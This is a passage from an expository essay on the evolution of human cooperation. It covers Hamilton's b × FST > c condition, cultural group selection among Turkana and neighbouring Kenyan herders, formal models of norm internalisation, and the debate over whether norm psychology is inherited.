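The first covariance measures how far compliers tend to live among other compliers. Because xⱼ is simply the average of xᵢⱼ within a group, this covariance equals the variance between groups, Var(xⱼ). Dividing the right-hand side by the total variance, Var(xᵢⱼ), leaves b × FST − c, where FST is the share of all the variation that lies between groups. The norm therefore spreads when

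b × FST > c

The biologist W. D. Hamilton derived this condition in 1975, as Beheim and Bell recount in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024). FST runs from 0, when all groups have the same mixture of people, to 1, when everyone in a group is alike and the groups differ. It plays the same role as relatedness in explaining why animals help their kin, because in both cases the benefits of helping must go mostly to other helpers.

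A norm can decline within every group and still spread overall, as an invented example shows. Two villages of equal size have a norm with b = 0.5 and c = 0.05. In the first village, 80% of people keep it, and in the second, 20% do. FST is 0.36, so b × FST is 0.18, well above c. In the first village, compliers get a payoff of 1.35 and the others get 1.40, so the share of compliers falls to 79.4%. In the second, the payoffs are 1.05 and 1.10, and the share falls to 19.3%. But the first village's influence on the next generation grows by a factor of 1.36 and the second's by only 1.09, so the share of compliers across both villages rises from 50% to 52.7%.

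If the villages had started at 60% and 40%, FST would have been only 0.04 and the overall share would have fallen to 49.4%. So a norm that is very good for the group can fail because the groups are too similar. The condition also describes only a single step. In the first example, the better village slowly loses its compliers, and unless something renews the difference between the villages, the norm will eventually disappear from both.

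### Culture varies more between groups than genes do

Most biologists doubt that group selection on genes has much effect, because it requires lasting differences between groups. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, explain that migration quickly mixes the genes of neighbouring groups unless very few people move. Differences in altruistic traits are even harder to maintain, because selection favours selfish people in every group and so makes the groups more alike.

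Culture can resist this mixing. A woman who marries into another group brings all her genes, but she may adopt her new neighbours' norms, and her children can learn norms from people who are not their parents. Conformist bias and punishment push newcomers towards the local norms. Differences of dialect or dress also help, since children can use them to choose whom to imitate.

Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic variation between groups in 2009. They calculated cultural FST, the share of all variation in cultural traits that lies between groups, from answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. For neighbouring countries it averaged about 0.08, against about 0.005 for genes. At the genetic figure, the group's benefit would have to be more than 200 times the individual's loss. At the cultural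 figure, 12.5 times would be enough, and at an FST of 0.2, which some pairs of groups reach, five times would be. Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* quotes their conclusion that there was "much greater scope" for this kind of selection on culture than on genes. They thought they had probably underestimated the cultural differences.

Later surveys found similar results. Richerson and colleagues consistently found cultural FST values above 0.01 for political, religious, ethnic and other groups, with a few traits above 0.6. For competition between groups to favor a norm at 0.01, the benefit to the group must be 100 times the loss to the individuals who follow it, while at 0.6 a benefit of less than twice the loss is enough.

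These averages show that selection between groups could work on culture, but how much groups differ depends on the norm. A survey may find large differences over religion and small ones over whether to help a stranger, and only the second finding is relevant to how a norm of helping strangers spreads. Schools, laws and national media also create much of the difference between modern countries, and most human groups in history did not have them.

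The condition b × FST > c assumes that complying always puts an individual at the same disadvantage, but punishment can make complying the better choice wherever the norm is already common. Competition between groups then only has to favour some stable norms over others, and no longer has to offset the norm's decline within each group.

Beheim and Bell found that when payoffs depend on how common a behaviour is, larger differences between groups still help a beneficial norm in dilemmas where people are tempted to let others do the work, but can hinder it in other situations. A whaling crew from Lamalera in Indonesia needs a harpooner, a helmsman and a man to bail, and it relies on carpenters and smiths ashore. If everyone in each group does the same job, no group can catch a whale. Large differences can also slow the spread of a better convention, because whole groups keep following a worse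 one that works well enough as long as everyone follows it. A high cultural FST is therefore good evidence for cultural group selection only if the norm solves a problem in which differences between groups help it spread.

### Cooperation among Kenyan herders

If competition between groups shaped norms of cooperation, those norms should favour the kinds of group that differ most from one another in culture. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), which studied the Turkana and three of their neighbours, the Samburu, Rendille and Borana. All four peoples herd animals in dry country, share no government of their own, and compete for pasture and water, sometimes by raiding.

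Handley and Mathew illustrate the prediction with two imaginary norms. One forbids a man to steal animals from anyone who follows the same norm. The other only forbids him to steal from relatives. Each norm spreads through a different population whose members learn from one another, but followers of the second go on robbing each other. Their population should therefore grow more slowly, lose members to the first population, or copy its norm. A man in the second population cannot protect himself by adopting the first norm alone, because he would break the local rules and still lose his cattle. Over time, the group that people protect should come to match the group that shares their culture.

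Handley and Mathew measured cultural differences by asking 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about how people should behave. The statements covered cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life, and customs that mark group membership. For each statement, the researchers calculated FST by comparing the shares of people who agreed in two groups, then averaged the results. FST ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people or between Turkana territories, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples. In the simple model, a norm that favours one's own clan over others would need a benefit at least 17 times its cost, while a norm that favours one's own people would need a benefit between about 5 and 11 times its cost.

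To measure cooperation, they used 16 short stories, 12 in which the main character could help a stranger, for instance by sharing a well, and four in which he could harm one, for instance by stealing livestock. The stranger came from the character's own clan, from another clan of the same people, or from a different people, and each participant heard about only one kind of stranger. The Turkana versions also included some about territories, and some Rendille heard about a Samburu stranger. Participants said whether the character had acted rightly or wrongly.

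As cultural difference (FST) rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a person would endorse the cooperative act almost halved. This decline appeared in all 15 subpopulations and for every story. People were most willing to help someone from another group when the story involved a hungry woman who needed relief food or an injured man on his way to hospital, and least willing to let a stranger sell their cow in town and bring back the money. FST and distance together accounted for about 18% of the variation in answers. Adding differences between individuals, stories and local groups raised this to 57%.

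When Handley and Mathew divided the 49 norms by subject, differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best, and the only other subject with a significant effect was customs that mark group membership. They take this as a sign that warfare has been an especially strong source of selection, though they admit they could not have predicted the result.

There were two exceptions. The Borana were unusually willing to help members of other peoples, which Handley and Mathew connect with Islam and its wider ethic of giving. The Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with other Rendille clans, although the other clans were culturally closer to them. Kenya has only about 60,000 Rendille and about 250,000 Samburu, and the Rendille depend on their stronger neighbours' goodwill, so this norm looks more like a sensible policy that elders might have agreed on.

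The study recorded what people said was right, but not what they did. This is a smaller weakness than it would be in a study of behaviour, because the theory is about norms, and approval is a large part of a norm. But a man who says in an interview that it's wrong to steal a stranger's goat may still steal it.

Culture is harder to separate from geography. Across the groups in the study, cultural FST and distance had a correlation of 0.93, so groups that lived farther apart nearly always differed more in culture. In the statistical analysis, cultural FST predicted cooperation and distance had no significant effect, but the two measures are so similar that this result depends on a few cases. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms have a correlation of only 0.63 with distance and are still the best predictor of cooperation. They think that distance makes cultures diverge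 and that cultural difference then affects cooperation.

The design also makes the result harder to interpret, because every participant who heard about a stranger from another, unspecified people had the same FST value, the average for all six pairs of peoples. The analysis therefore rests on a few distinct values, and much of the result comes from the contrast between strangers from a participant's own people and strangers from another. Cultural group selection predicts this contrast, but so does any theory that people favour their own group. Causation could also run the other way, since peoples who trade and intermarry peacefully have more chance to become alike. The study did test the theory, since cooperation could have followed clan or territory and did not, but the result does not distinguish cultural group selection from these other explanations.

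### The dispute over group selection

The critics mostly accept that groups have competed and that some had better rules, but they doubt that this competition explains much about human cooperation. One alternative is Manvir Singh's theory of subjective selection, which he set out for rules in a 2017 paper with Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki. If leaders and ordinary members each push for rules that suit them, the resulting rules may help the group even if groups don't compete.

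Small raids fit this account well. *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes how, in the most common kind of small-scale warfare, nobody forces men to join a raiding party, and many drop out before it attacks. Successful warriors gain status or goods, and a few enthusiasts do much of the fighting. Of 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60% had done so only once, while one man had taken part in 16. Such raids need some keen young men and a reward, but perhaps no norm of sacrifice.

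Turkana raids are harder to explain this way, because they involve hundreds of men and the community punishes those who hold back. Turkana norms also apply to a surprisingly large group. In other story experiments described by Richerson and colleagues, Turkana raiders strongly approved of men who took animals from another people and strongly condemned men who took them from another Turkana territory, even though the loot would have enriched the raiders' own territory in both cases.

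Handley and Mathew argue that if self-interest explained the norms, restraint would extend beyond the ethnic boundary. In one Turkana area, raiding causes about half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and their elders sometimes try to negotiate peace, yet the norms still encourage raids on other peoples. The argument is only partly convincing. Two groups of self-interested people can fail to make peace because neither trusts the other and nobody can enforce a treaty. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the restraint that Turkana herders show towards nearly a million fellow Turkana, most of whom they will never meet. Punishment can explain why a man shows this restraint today, but not why the norm covers all the Turkana and nobody else.

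Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton prefer to explain kindness to strangers by a psychology that evolved because it benefited individuals. In a 2011 paper with Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, they pointed out that nobody can be sure of never meeting a stranger again. Suppose that helping means giving up 1 unit of benefit and that a lasting partnership would bring 10. Helping is then worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is more than one in ten. Natural selection could therefore make people generous even in encounters that seem to be one-offs, because a wasted favour is a smaller loss than a missed partnership. This psychology would have evolved in small societies, and in a modern city it would lead people to help many strangers they never see again.

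Handley and Mathew reply that this theory predicts more cooperation with people who live nearby, whom one is more likely to meet, but distance had no clear effect in Kenya. The reply is weak because distance and culture are so closely correlated there. Turkana warfare is better evidence against the theory. A man who risks his life beside several hundred others, most of whom he does not deal with from day to day, is not making a low-risk bet on a future friendship. But Krasnow and Delton could agree that punishment makes him cooperate and still deny that group selection produced the punishment.

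In a commentary on Richerson and colleagues' article, Krasnow and Delton also complained that the theory mostly explains things everyone already knew, such as that people punish each other and have religions. A good theory ought to predict something new. The Kenyan study partly answers this objection, since Handley and Mathew derived a prediction before collecting the data. They also cite research finding that firms facing more competition became more cooperative internally. That result bears directly on the causal claim, because it links a change in competition to a change in cooperation. But it may not apply to herders or foragers, who have no managers to impose new rules when times are hard.

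Another commentary on the same article concerned the burden of proof. Richerson and colleagues had argued that people inherit norms culturally, that groups with different norms compete, and that the outcome often depends on those differences. They concluded that no existing alternative was clearly a complete explanation of human cooperation. But a theory is not true just because its rivals are incomplete, and all these conditions could hold while competition between groups had only a minor effect. Supporters of cultural group selection have so far shown that it can happen and probably does, but Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure how much it contributes compared with other processes.

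Daniel Smith's 2020 review, *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, raises a different objection. Smith agrees that cultural groups compete, but doubts that conformity and indiscriminate punishment keep their norms stable as they do. People seem to judge their norms and change them when they can, often for selfish reasons. Even selfish people will often choose rules that help the group, because their own fortunes depend partly on the group's, especially during a conflict. The Rendille's friendliness towards the Samburu is a good example.

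A supporter of group selection can accept most of this. Two of the three routes, migration and imitation, already depend on people's choices. People who design a rule also cannot foresee all its effects, so competition may determine which of many well-meant rules lasts. The remaining disagreement is about how much people understand. Group competition plays a small role in selecting norms if people can usually tell which ones will benefit them, and a larger one if they are often as uncertain as the Fijian women were about their food taboos.

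### Whom a successful norm serves

In the equation, each member of a group that fully keeps the norm receives 1 + b − c, while each member of a group without it receives 1. These payoffs measure whatever makes the norm spread, which may be children, converts or captured land. When b is larger than c, the first group's higher payoff therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its members live better lives.

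Norms can help a group grow without improving its members' welfare. Richerson and colleagues report that the most traditional Anabaptist communities in North America, such as the Old Order groups, are growing faster than almost any other subculture there. Their norms encourage large families and discourage contact with outsiders, so few people leave. The norms clearly succeed at making these communities grow, but that growth does not show whether a particular mother wanted so many children, or would have wanted them if she had grown up elsewhere.

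Warfare shows the conflict more sharply. Mathew puts a Turkana warrior's risk of death at about 1% per raid. A man who went on twenty raids would have roughly an 18% chance of dying on one of them, while people who stayed at home would share in the pasture and security he helped to win. Going may still be his best choice because his age mates are ready to beat and fine a coward, but he might be much better off if neither his people nor their neighbours raided at all. The neighbours, who lose their cattle and some of their men, have no say in the norm.

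Other norms that help a group succeed also help nearly everyone in it. A rule against stealing from fellow Turkana protects the herder who follows it as well as his neighbour. This rule and the rule about joining raids could both have spread through competition between groups, and a man could grow up obeying both without asking whom they benefit. He might leave his neighbour's goats alone because he thinks theft is wrong, but join a raid because he is afraid of a beating.

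## How a social norm becomes a personal goal

An onlooker can see that the Turkana herder leaves his neighbour's goats alone and joins the raid, but not why he follows these norms. To learn that, the onlooker would have to know what would make the herder stop following them.

### Three reasons to obey

People who obey a norm from fear of sanctions, such as a beating, a fine or a bad name, stop when they can get away with it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes a different reason, conditional compliance, in which a person follows a norm because, and as long as, she believes that enough other people follow it and think she should too. Many people queue for this reason. They don't expect anyone to hit them for pushing in, but if the queue dissolved into a crowd, they would push like everybody else. A person who has internalised a norm follows it as an end in itself, even when nobody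 would see or punish a violation.

Suppose nobody could find out who took the goats. A herder who obeyed only from fear would take them. One who complied conditionally might still hold back, because his neighbours would still be following the rule and expecting him to follow it too. If stealing became common and people stopped minding it, the conditional complier would join in, but a herder who had internalised the norm would still leave the goats alone.

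Some everyday behaviour looks like internalisation, such as tipping in a restaurant one will never visit again. In laboratory games, people who interact anonymously and only once still give away more money than they have to, and some pay to punish a player who has treated somebody else badly. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reviews this evidence and doubts that it applies to ordinary life. Participants may want to impress the experimenter, who is always watching. Studies in more natural settings find that Western adults rarely sacrifice anything to punish someone on a stranger's behalf when no one is looking.

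A person can also be attached to the group more than to the rule. The herder may spare the goats because he is Turkana and that is how Turkana behave. In that case, he might drop the rule if he stopped thinking of himself as Turkana. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* argues that people can internalise a norm, an identity or both, and that theories of norm-following have neglected identity. The article quotes the sociologist John Finley Scott's remark that internalisation is a metaphor. The metaphor implies that something moves into the mind from outside, but doesn't specify what.

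### A formula for mixed motives

Most people probably obey most norms for several reasons at once. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, review attempts to express this mixture mathematically. The fullest version comes from Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*. Imagine a hunter deciding what share x of his catch to give away. He chooses the x that makes the following sum as large as possible (some letters differ from the original):

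u(x) = A₀π(x, e) − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − d)² − ½A₃(x − e)² − ½A₄(x − G)²

The first term is his material payoff π, which depends on what he gives and on e, the share he expects others to give. The second involves his personal norm y, the share he thinks he ought to give. Giving more or less than this causes him cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against his own convictions. The third term is the loss from his peers' disapproval, where d is the share he believes they think he should give. The fourth is conformity, a dislike of acting differently from how others actually act. The fifth involves G, the share that an authority such as a chief, a church or a government promotes. The weights A₀ to A₄ measure how much each consideration matters to him, and they differ from person to person.

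If giving simply costs him the meat, so that π = −x, the best choice is

x = (A₁y + A₂d + A₃e + A₄G − A₀) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄)

or zero if this comes out negative. He gives a weighted average of the four standards, less something for self-interest. Take three hunters with A₀ = 0.4 who all face a standard of one half. One cares only about his personal norm, another only about disapproval and another only about conformity, each with a weight of 4. All three give away 40% of their catch, and nobody could tell them apart by watching. If they hunt where no one can see what they catch, the hunter who cares about disapproval keeps everything and the others still give 40%. If they learn that everyone else has stopped sharing, the conformist stops too, and the hunter with the personal norm carries on.

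But if his family is hungry and the meat matters five times as much, A₀ rises to 2 and his best choice falls to zero. In this formula, an internalised norm is one weight among others, so a man who breaks it under pressure may still hold it sincerely.

The formula only roughly fits Bicchieri's account. Her conditional compliers follow a norm only if they believe both that others follow it and that others expect them to follow it. The formula adds the two beliefs together, so a strong enough urge to conform can make up for the absence of any expectation.

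The personal norm itself changes with experience. After each round it moves to

y' = y + α(x − y) + β(X − y) + γ(G − y)

where X is the average behaviour the hunter sees around him, and α, β and γ measure how far he adjusts his convictions to his own conduct, to his peers and to the authority. Suppose α is 0.1, the other two are zero, and a hunter who sees no duty to share gives 40% of every catch out of fear. After ten hunts he will think he ought to give about 26%. Fear can therefore turn into conviction, because people dislike believing one thing and doing another.

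Convictions can also follow self-interest. When no authority intervenes and nobody is too stubborn to change, the average behaviour in Gavrilets's model settles where it brings people the highest material payoff, and they come to believe in what they are doing. Messages from an authority can hold behaviour away from that point, but they can also provoke people into doing the opposite. Denis Tverskoi and colleagues compared the model with a long experiment in which people drew on a shared resource, and the simulated averages matched the real ones well. They had estimated the model's parameters from the same experiment, so the match shows that the equations can describe such behaviour, but not that people's minds work this way.

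Punishing people who break a norm doesn't prove that the punisher believes in it either. In a model by Damon Centola and colleagues, people who privately oppose a norm obey it under pressure and then punish those who break it. In the model, a small group of believers can set off a cascade that leaves nearly everyone enforcing a norm that few want.

### Learning a norm in childhood

Children start enforcing norms early. In studies that Heyes summarises, three-year-olds protest with remarks such as "No, it does not go like this!" when a puppet does something differently from an adult. Between three and five, children can distinguish what people should do from what they happen to do. Six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish someone who has divided things unfairly between two other people. By nine, children in different societies have different ideas of fairness.

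A child who scolds a puppet may still break the same rule when nobody is looking, so these studies are better evidence of enforcement than of internalisation. Brain studies are slightly better evidence of internalisation. In several experiments, adults judged faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed with them. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, much as food or money does, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (Kido and Takezawa, 2024) cites other studies of reward responses as a sign that people experience compliance as a goal rather than a burden. Reward responses alone don't show this, because money also produces them, and most people want money for what it buys.

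A better test removes the original reason for a behaviour and checks whether the desire remains. Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe such a test on rats. The rats repeatedly saw a visual cue just before they received sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar together with lithium chloride, which made them sick and put them off the sugar. Later, the rats repeatedly pressed a lever that produced the cue without any sugar. They no longer wanted the sugar, so they cannot have wanted the cue as a way to get it. In this process, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement, something neutral that regularly comes before a reward or a punishment acquires a value of its own.

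Rigoli and Lennon think that people acquire many of their values this way. Their example is a medieval French serf whose lord punishes disobedience. At first the serf obeys to avoid punishment, but after enough of these experiences he values obedience in itself. Some of the punishments he learns from can be other people's. In one experiment, some children saw other children receive a reward after a visual cue. Later, even when no reward followed, they did more to make the cue appear than children who had seen neither cue nor reward. Stories and rumours about what happened to people who disobeyed could have the same effect.

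They also describe a more direct route, which they call imitative incentive learning. Children aged three to five did a task in which each correct answer earned them a plastic disc, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched others their age receive discs, without seeing what those others had done to earn them. Afterwards, the discs did improve the children's performance. Rigoli and Lennon interpret this to mean that the children inferred that their peers wanted discs and came to want them too.

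This experiment is weaker evidence than the one with rats because nobody checked why the children wanted the discs. They may have guessed that they could exchange them for something good. Rigoli and Lennon claim only that the result is consistent with their interpretation, and they admit that the same doubt applies to prestige bias. A man who copies an admired person's haircut may have come to like it, or he may want people to admire him too. No one has yet established when copying an admired person changes what the copier wants, so Henrich's suggestion that a young hunter adopts the goals of the hunter he copies, as well as his arrows, is still unconfirmed.

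Still, the rats show that learning can create a new goal. This counts against the strictest form of subjective selection, in which people adopt new means but keep the goals they were born with. It does not show how much of a grown man's sense of honour arose this way. Conditioned reinforcers tend to lose their value once they no longer lead to anything, so the serf's love of obedience should fade if the lord stops punishing. Rigoli and Lennon argue that imitation slows this decline, because learners keep copying the majority, who still hold the old value. Rituals and taboos could outlast their original rewards for the same reason.

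When circumstances change a lot, new experiences may outweigh what people learned before. Rigoli and Lennon cite historians who argue that the Black Death, by killing a third of Europe's population, greatly strengthened the surviving peasants' bargaining position. On this account, the peasants came to want freedom, and they revolted repeatedly over the following decades. But the revolts don't show that the peasants' goals changed, because peasants who had always wanted freedom would also have revolted once they saw a chance of getting it.

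Internalisation is also easy to confuse with habit. Heyes imagines a Victorian child who stands up whenever an adult enters the room. The child starts because standing earns her smiles and attention. After many repetitions the feeling of standing up may become pleasant in itself, which would be conditioned reinforcement. Or she may do it automatically and find it hard to stop even if somebody tells her to. Such a habit would survive both the removal of punishment and a change in other people's behaviour, although the child has no wish to stand.

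### How genes for internalising could spread

Someone who values a norm for its own sake will sometimes follow it even when they would benefit from breaking it. Within a group, natural selection should therefore work against genes that lead people to value norms this way, unless something about living with norms gives those genes an advantage.

Culture can change which genes selection favours. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning. In populations with a long history of dairying, many adults keep it because they carry genetic variants that maintain production of the enzyme lactase. Dairying made these variants useful. This is the standard example of gene–culture coevolution, in which culture affects which genes are favoured and genes affect which culture can be learned. Rigoli and Lennon note that Richard Evershed and colleagues questioned the usual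 explanation in 2022. Evershed's group thinks famine and disease caused much of the selection by making undigested lactose dangerous. Even so, the variants would not have helped adults who drank no milk.

Norms could have favoured a capacity to internalise in a similar way. The economist Herbert Gintis modelled a single gene that controls this capacity and showed that the gene is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it, if the norm people internalise helps them survive and reproduce (Gintis 2003). In *The genetic side of gene-culture coevolution*, Gintis (2004) described the internal sanctions as shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem. Once the capacity exists, norms of self-sacrifice can "hitchhike" on it. In an invented example, carriers of the gene take to heart whatever their parents teach them. Nine of the lessons each add 1% to the number of their surviving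 children and one lesson in self-sacrifice subtracts 5%, so carriers still have 4% more surviving children than people without the gene.

The argument works only if people cannot choose which norms to internalise, because a mutant who internalised the nine useful lessons and ignored the harmful one would do better still. Like Henrich and Boyd's defence of conformity, Gintis's explanation therefore depends on useful norms being hard to tell from harmful ones.

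Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, added competition between groups. In their simulation, people live in groups and face 40 joint tasks in a lifetime. Each time, a person decides whether to take part (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and whether to punish those who don't (z = 1) or leave them alone (z = 0). After each task, some of them reconsider and choose the combination that maximises

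u(x, z) = (1 − n)π(x, z) + n(v₁x + v₂z)

where π is the material payoff, v₁ is the value the group's norms attach to taking part, and v₂ is the value they attach to punishing. The number n, between 0 and 1, is a person's inherited ability to internalise norms. Someone with n = 0 considers only the payoff, and someone with n = 1 always takes part and always punishes. Everyone starts with an n between 0 and 0.05. At the end of each generation, the more successful groups are more likely to leave descendants, and so are the people with the highest payoffs within each group. Children inherit n with occasional mutations, and half of them move to other groups.

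NIMBioS, Gavrilets's research institute in Tennessee, calls the two kinds of joint task "us-vs.-nature" and "us-vs.-them". In the game against nature, groups defend themselves against predators, hunt, or raise young together, and one group's success doesn't reduce another's. In the game against other groups, they compete for things like territory, mates or trade routes. A group's success in this game depends on its total effort divided by the average effort of all groups, so it gains only by outdoing the rest.

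Over 10,000 generations, the ability to internalise norms evolved in both games and under a wide range of conditions. *Conform to the norm* (Freiberger, 2017) describes a run in which the change was abrupt. Nearly everyone was selfish until shortly before the 2,500th generation, when n jumped and cooperation became widespread. Most people usually ended up with intermediate values of n, but some populations also contained a few people who would sacrifice anything for the group and a few who were unaffected by norms.

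Norms that promoted punishment were much more effective than norms that promoted only taking part. A simplified calculation may explain why. Say that a person loses c by taking part and that nobody punishes. If we ignore the small share of the group's gain that comes back to him, he takes part only if nv₁ is greater than (1 − n)c, which means that n must exceed c/(c + v₁). If c and v₁ are both 1, he needs an n of more than 0.5, ten times the highest starting value. But if he loses only 0.1 by punishing and v₂ is 1, he will punish with an n of just over 0.09, which a few mutations can produce. His punishment then makes shirking unprofitable for everyone around him, including people with an n of zero.

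Kido and Takezawa repeated the simulation with groups of 16 people, 121 combinations of v₁ and v₂, and 30,000 generations. Where the norm's value for punishing was sufficiently higher than its value for cooperating, over 80% of people cooperated, 30 to 50% punished, and the average n rose to between 0.2 and 0.4. When the values were 1 for cooperating and 0.5 for punishing, about 3% cooperated. Kido and Takezawa suggest that people who internalized such a norm were exploited by free riders and left few descendants, so cooperation did not evolve.

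Cooperation spread in these runs by cultural group selection. In a typical run, groups came to differ sharply in how much their members cooperated, but the genetic differences between them stayed small. Once more than half of a group's members punished, most of its members cooperated. Many of the cooperators were selfish people who had not internalised anything but lived among what Kido and Takezawa call vigilantes. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021) reports a similar pattern in another model, in which internalisers remain a minority but raise other people's cooperation where punishment is imperfect.

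Kido and Takezawa then gave people a separate inherited tendency to do what the rest of the group was doing. When this tendency started near zero, it stayed there, because conformity alone did not help anyone in these tasks. But conformity may be older than large-scale cooperation. It helps with learning what to eat or how to hunt, and some other primates and birds also show it. Conformity may therefore be an exaptation, a trait that evolved for one use and later acquired another. Feathers may have kept animals warm before any of them flew.

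In the last version of the model, people therefore began with an average conformity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooperation now evolved under many more norms. Even when the norm put no value on either cooperating or punishing, about 60% of people cooperated. Under the norm that had previously produced 3% cooperation, more than 70% did. In one run under that norm, conformity kept some groups cooperative for the first 300 generations or so, with hardly any punishment. Cooperation then fell to around half while groups of punishers appeared. By about the 2,500th generation, punishment and internalisation sustained cooperation, and conformity had almost disappeared. Early conformity had kept groups different for long enough for punishers to become established.

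This result depends on Kido and Takezawa's assumption that each generation begins with random behaviour. When they let children begin with their parents' behaviour instead, strong conformity preserved selfishness, and cooperation failed to emerge. The norms in their simulations also never change, and reward only cooperation and punishment. The simulations can therefore explain why people might come to care about norms, but not why they have particular norms.

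Inequality can also stop internalisation from evolving. *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies* (Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez, 2020) models people who fight in pairs over what their group has produced, with the higher-ranked fighter winning nine times out of ten. When nothing limited differences in rank, half the population worked and the other half took what they produced. Hardly anyone internalised the norm of cooperating, because those who might have gained from it almost never reproduced. Capping the differences in rank let people move up and down the ranks more, and a substantial degree of internalisation evolved.

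A different explanation needs no competition between groups. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* points out that if survival depends on sharing food, people do well to choose partners who enjoy sharing rather than those who merely calculate that it benefits them. Those partners then get more help, so genes for sincere commitment could spread. But people cannot see each other's motives directly, so they have to rely on signals that an insincere person would lose too much by faking. Henrich's credibility-enhancing displays, such as fasts and vows, might serve this purpose. The same article notes that Gavrilets and Richerson assume people can already learn norms through reward and punishment. Their model describes how the weight people give to those norms evolves.

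### Is norm psychology inherited?

Many researchers believe that genes supply mental mechanisms for dealing with norms. Chudek and Henrich call these mechanisms a norm psychology and hold that they evolved through a history of living with shared, enforced standards. The most detailed proposal is still one that the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich published in 2006. They propose that people are born with a kind of mental database for norms, and with a mechanism that fills it from the surrounding culture. This mechanism detects when people are following a norm, infers what the norm requires, and stores it. Another mechanism then produces a desire to comply with the stored norms and a desire to punish people who don't.

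Heyes disputes this. She accepts that every society has norms, that they matter enormously, that children pick them up early, and that people sometimes follow and enforce them for their own sake. But she denies that any of this implies a specialised inheritance. Societies everywhere face similar problems of cooperation and could have arrived at norms independently. Reading is also very important, yet it is far too recent for natural selection to have built a mechanism for it. Intrinsic motivation can be learned, as the rats' lever-pressing shows.

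Early development would be good evidence for an innate mechanism only if children knew more about norms than their surroundings could have taught them. Heyes doubts that they do. Adults constantly reveal what they approve of through tone of voice and casual remarks, even when they aren't trying to teach. For example, Western parents looking at a picture book with a child mention fairness more often when explaining why one should help members of one's own group than when explaining why one should help outsiders.

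Some of her evidence counts more directly against Sripada and Stich. A mechanism dedicated to norms ought to distinguish what people should do from what they usually do, but both children and adults confuse the two. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group commonly listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tended to find dubious conduct, such as paying cash to avoid tax, more justifiable the more common they thought it was.

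Heyes's own theory has two layers. Young children, like many animals, find familiar things pleasant and unfamiliar things unsettling. They are therefore friendlier to people who behave in the usual way, which rewards those people for complying with norms even if the children have no idea what a norm is. The ability to think that something is forbidden or required develops later and isn't complete until adulthood. Children build it from general reasoning and their understanding of other minds, guided by what adults and other children say about right and wrong. Heyes calls this ability a cognitive gadget, a mental skill that people inherit culturally, like literacy. Genes contribute better memory and learning, attention to faces and voices, and greater sensitivity to social rewards, but these all help people learn about everything, not only norms.

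Supporters of an inherited norm psychology can reply that literacy is a poor comparison, because reading usually takes years of instruction and most societies in history managed without it, whereas norms appear in every known society, with or without schools. This does not rule out Heyes's suggestion that societies converged. Supporters can also say that in small ancestral groups, what people commonly did was usually what they were required to do, so a norm mechanism that confused the two would rarely have gone wrong. Heyes considers this reply a fudge unless someone specifies the conditions in which the confusion was useful and shows that people still make the mistake in those conditions.

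An experiment on hidden punishment slightly supports the nativist side. Adults paid to punish offenders who would never know they had been punished, so they can't have been trying to improve the offenders' behaviour. They seem to have wanted retribution for its own sake. But Heyes accepts that people have this motive and denies only that it is special to humans or to norms. Laboratory mice, rats and hamsters will work for the chance to fight another of their kind, which suggests that they enjoy aggression. People who enjoy punishing may be drawing on a similar enjoyment of aggression, which is much older than norms.

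The simulations are compatible with both sides. In Gavrilets and Richerson's equation, n could represent either an innate norm database that influences behaviour more and more strongly or a general sensitivity to approval and blame, which Heyes also thinks evolved genetically. The equation describes how much weight a learned norm has relative to material gain, but not how the mind stores the norm.

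Comparing what children can do with what they have had the chance to learn would help decide between these accounts. If Heyes is right, children who hear more talk about what is fair or forbidden should learn to reason about norms sooner, and children who hear very little should have trouble with norms in general. If Sripada and Stich are right, the amount of talk should mostly affect which norms children learn. Heyes complains that researchers in this field have made little use of differences between individuals and groups within a society.

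The two views have different implications for how much human motives can vary. If genes supply a specific mechanism for acquiring norms, people everywhere should internalise the rules their community enforces, and societies should differ mainly in what those rules are. If genes supply only general learning abilities, societies could also differ in how readily their members turn rules into goals. Heyes concludes that parents, teachers and lawyers bear more responsibility than the nativist view implies, because they pass on the ability to hold norms as well as the norms.

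## How far motives differ between societies

If people adopt their community's norms as their own, people from different communities should want different things even when they face the same choice. Economists and anthropologists have tested this by offering people in very different societies the same choice, with real money.

### Dividing a day's wage

In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn who the other is. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer, and a proposer who knew that would offer as little as possible. University students usually offer half, and they refuse an offer of 20% about half the time.

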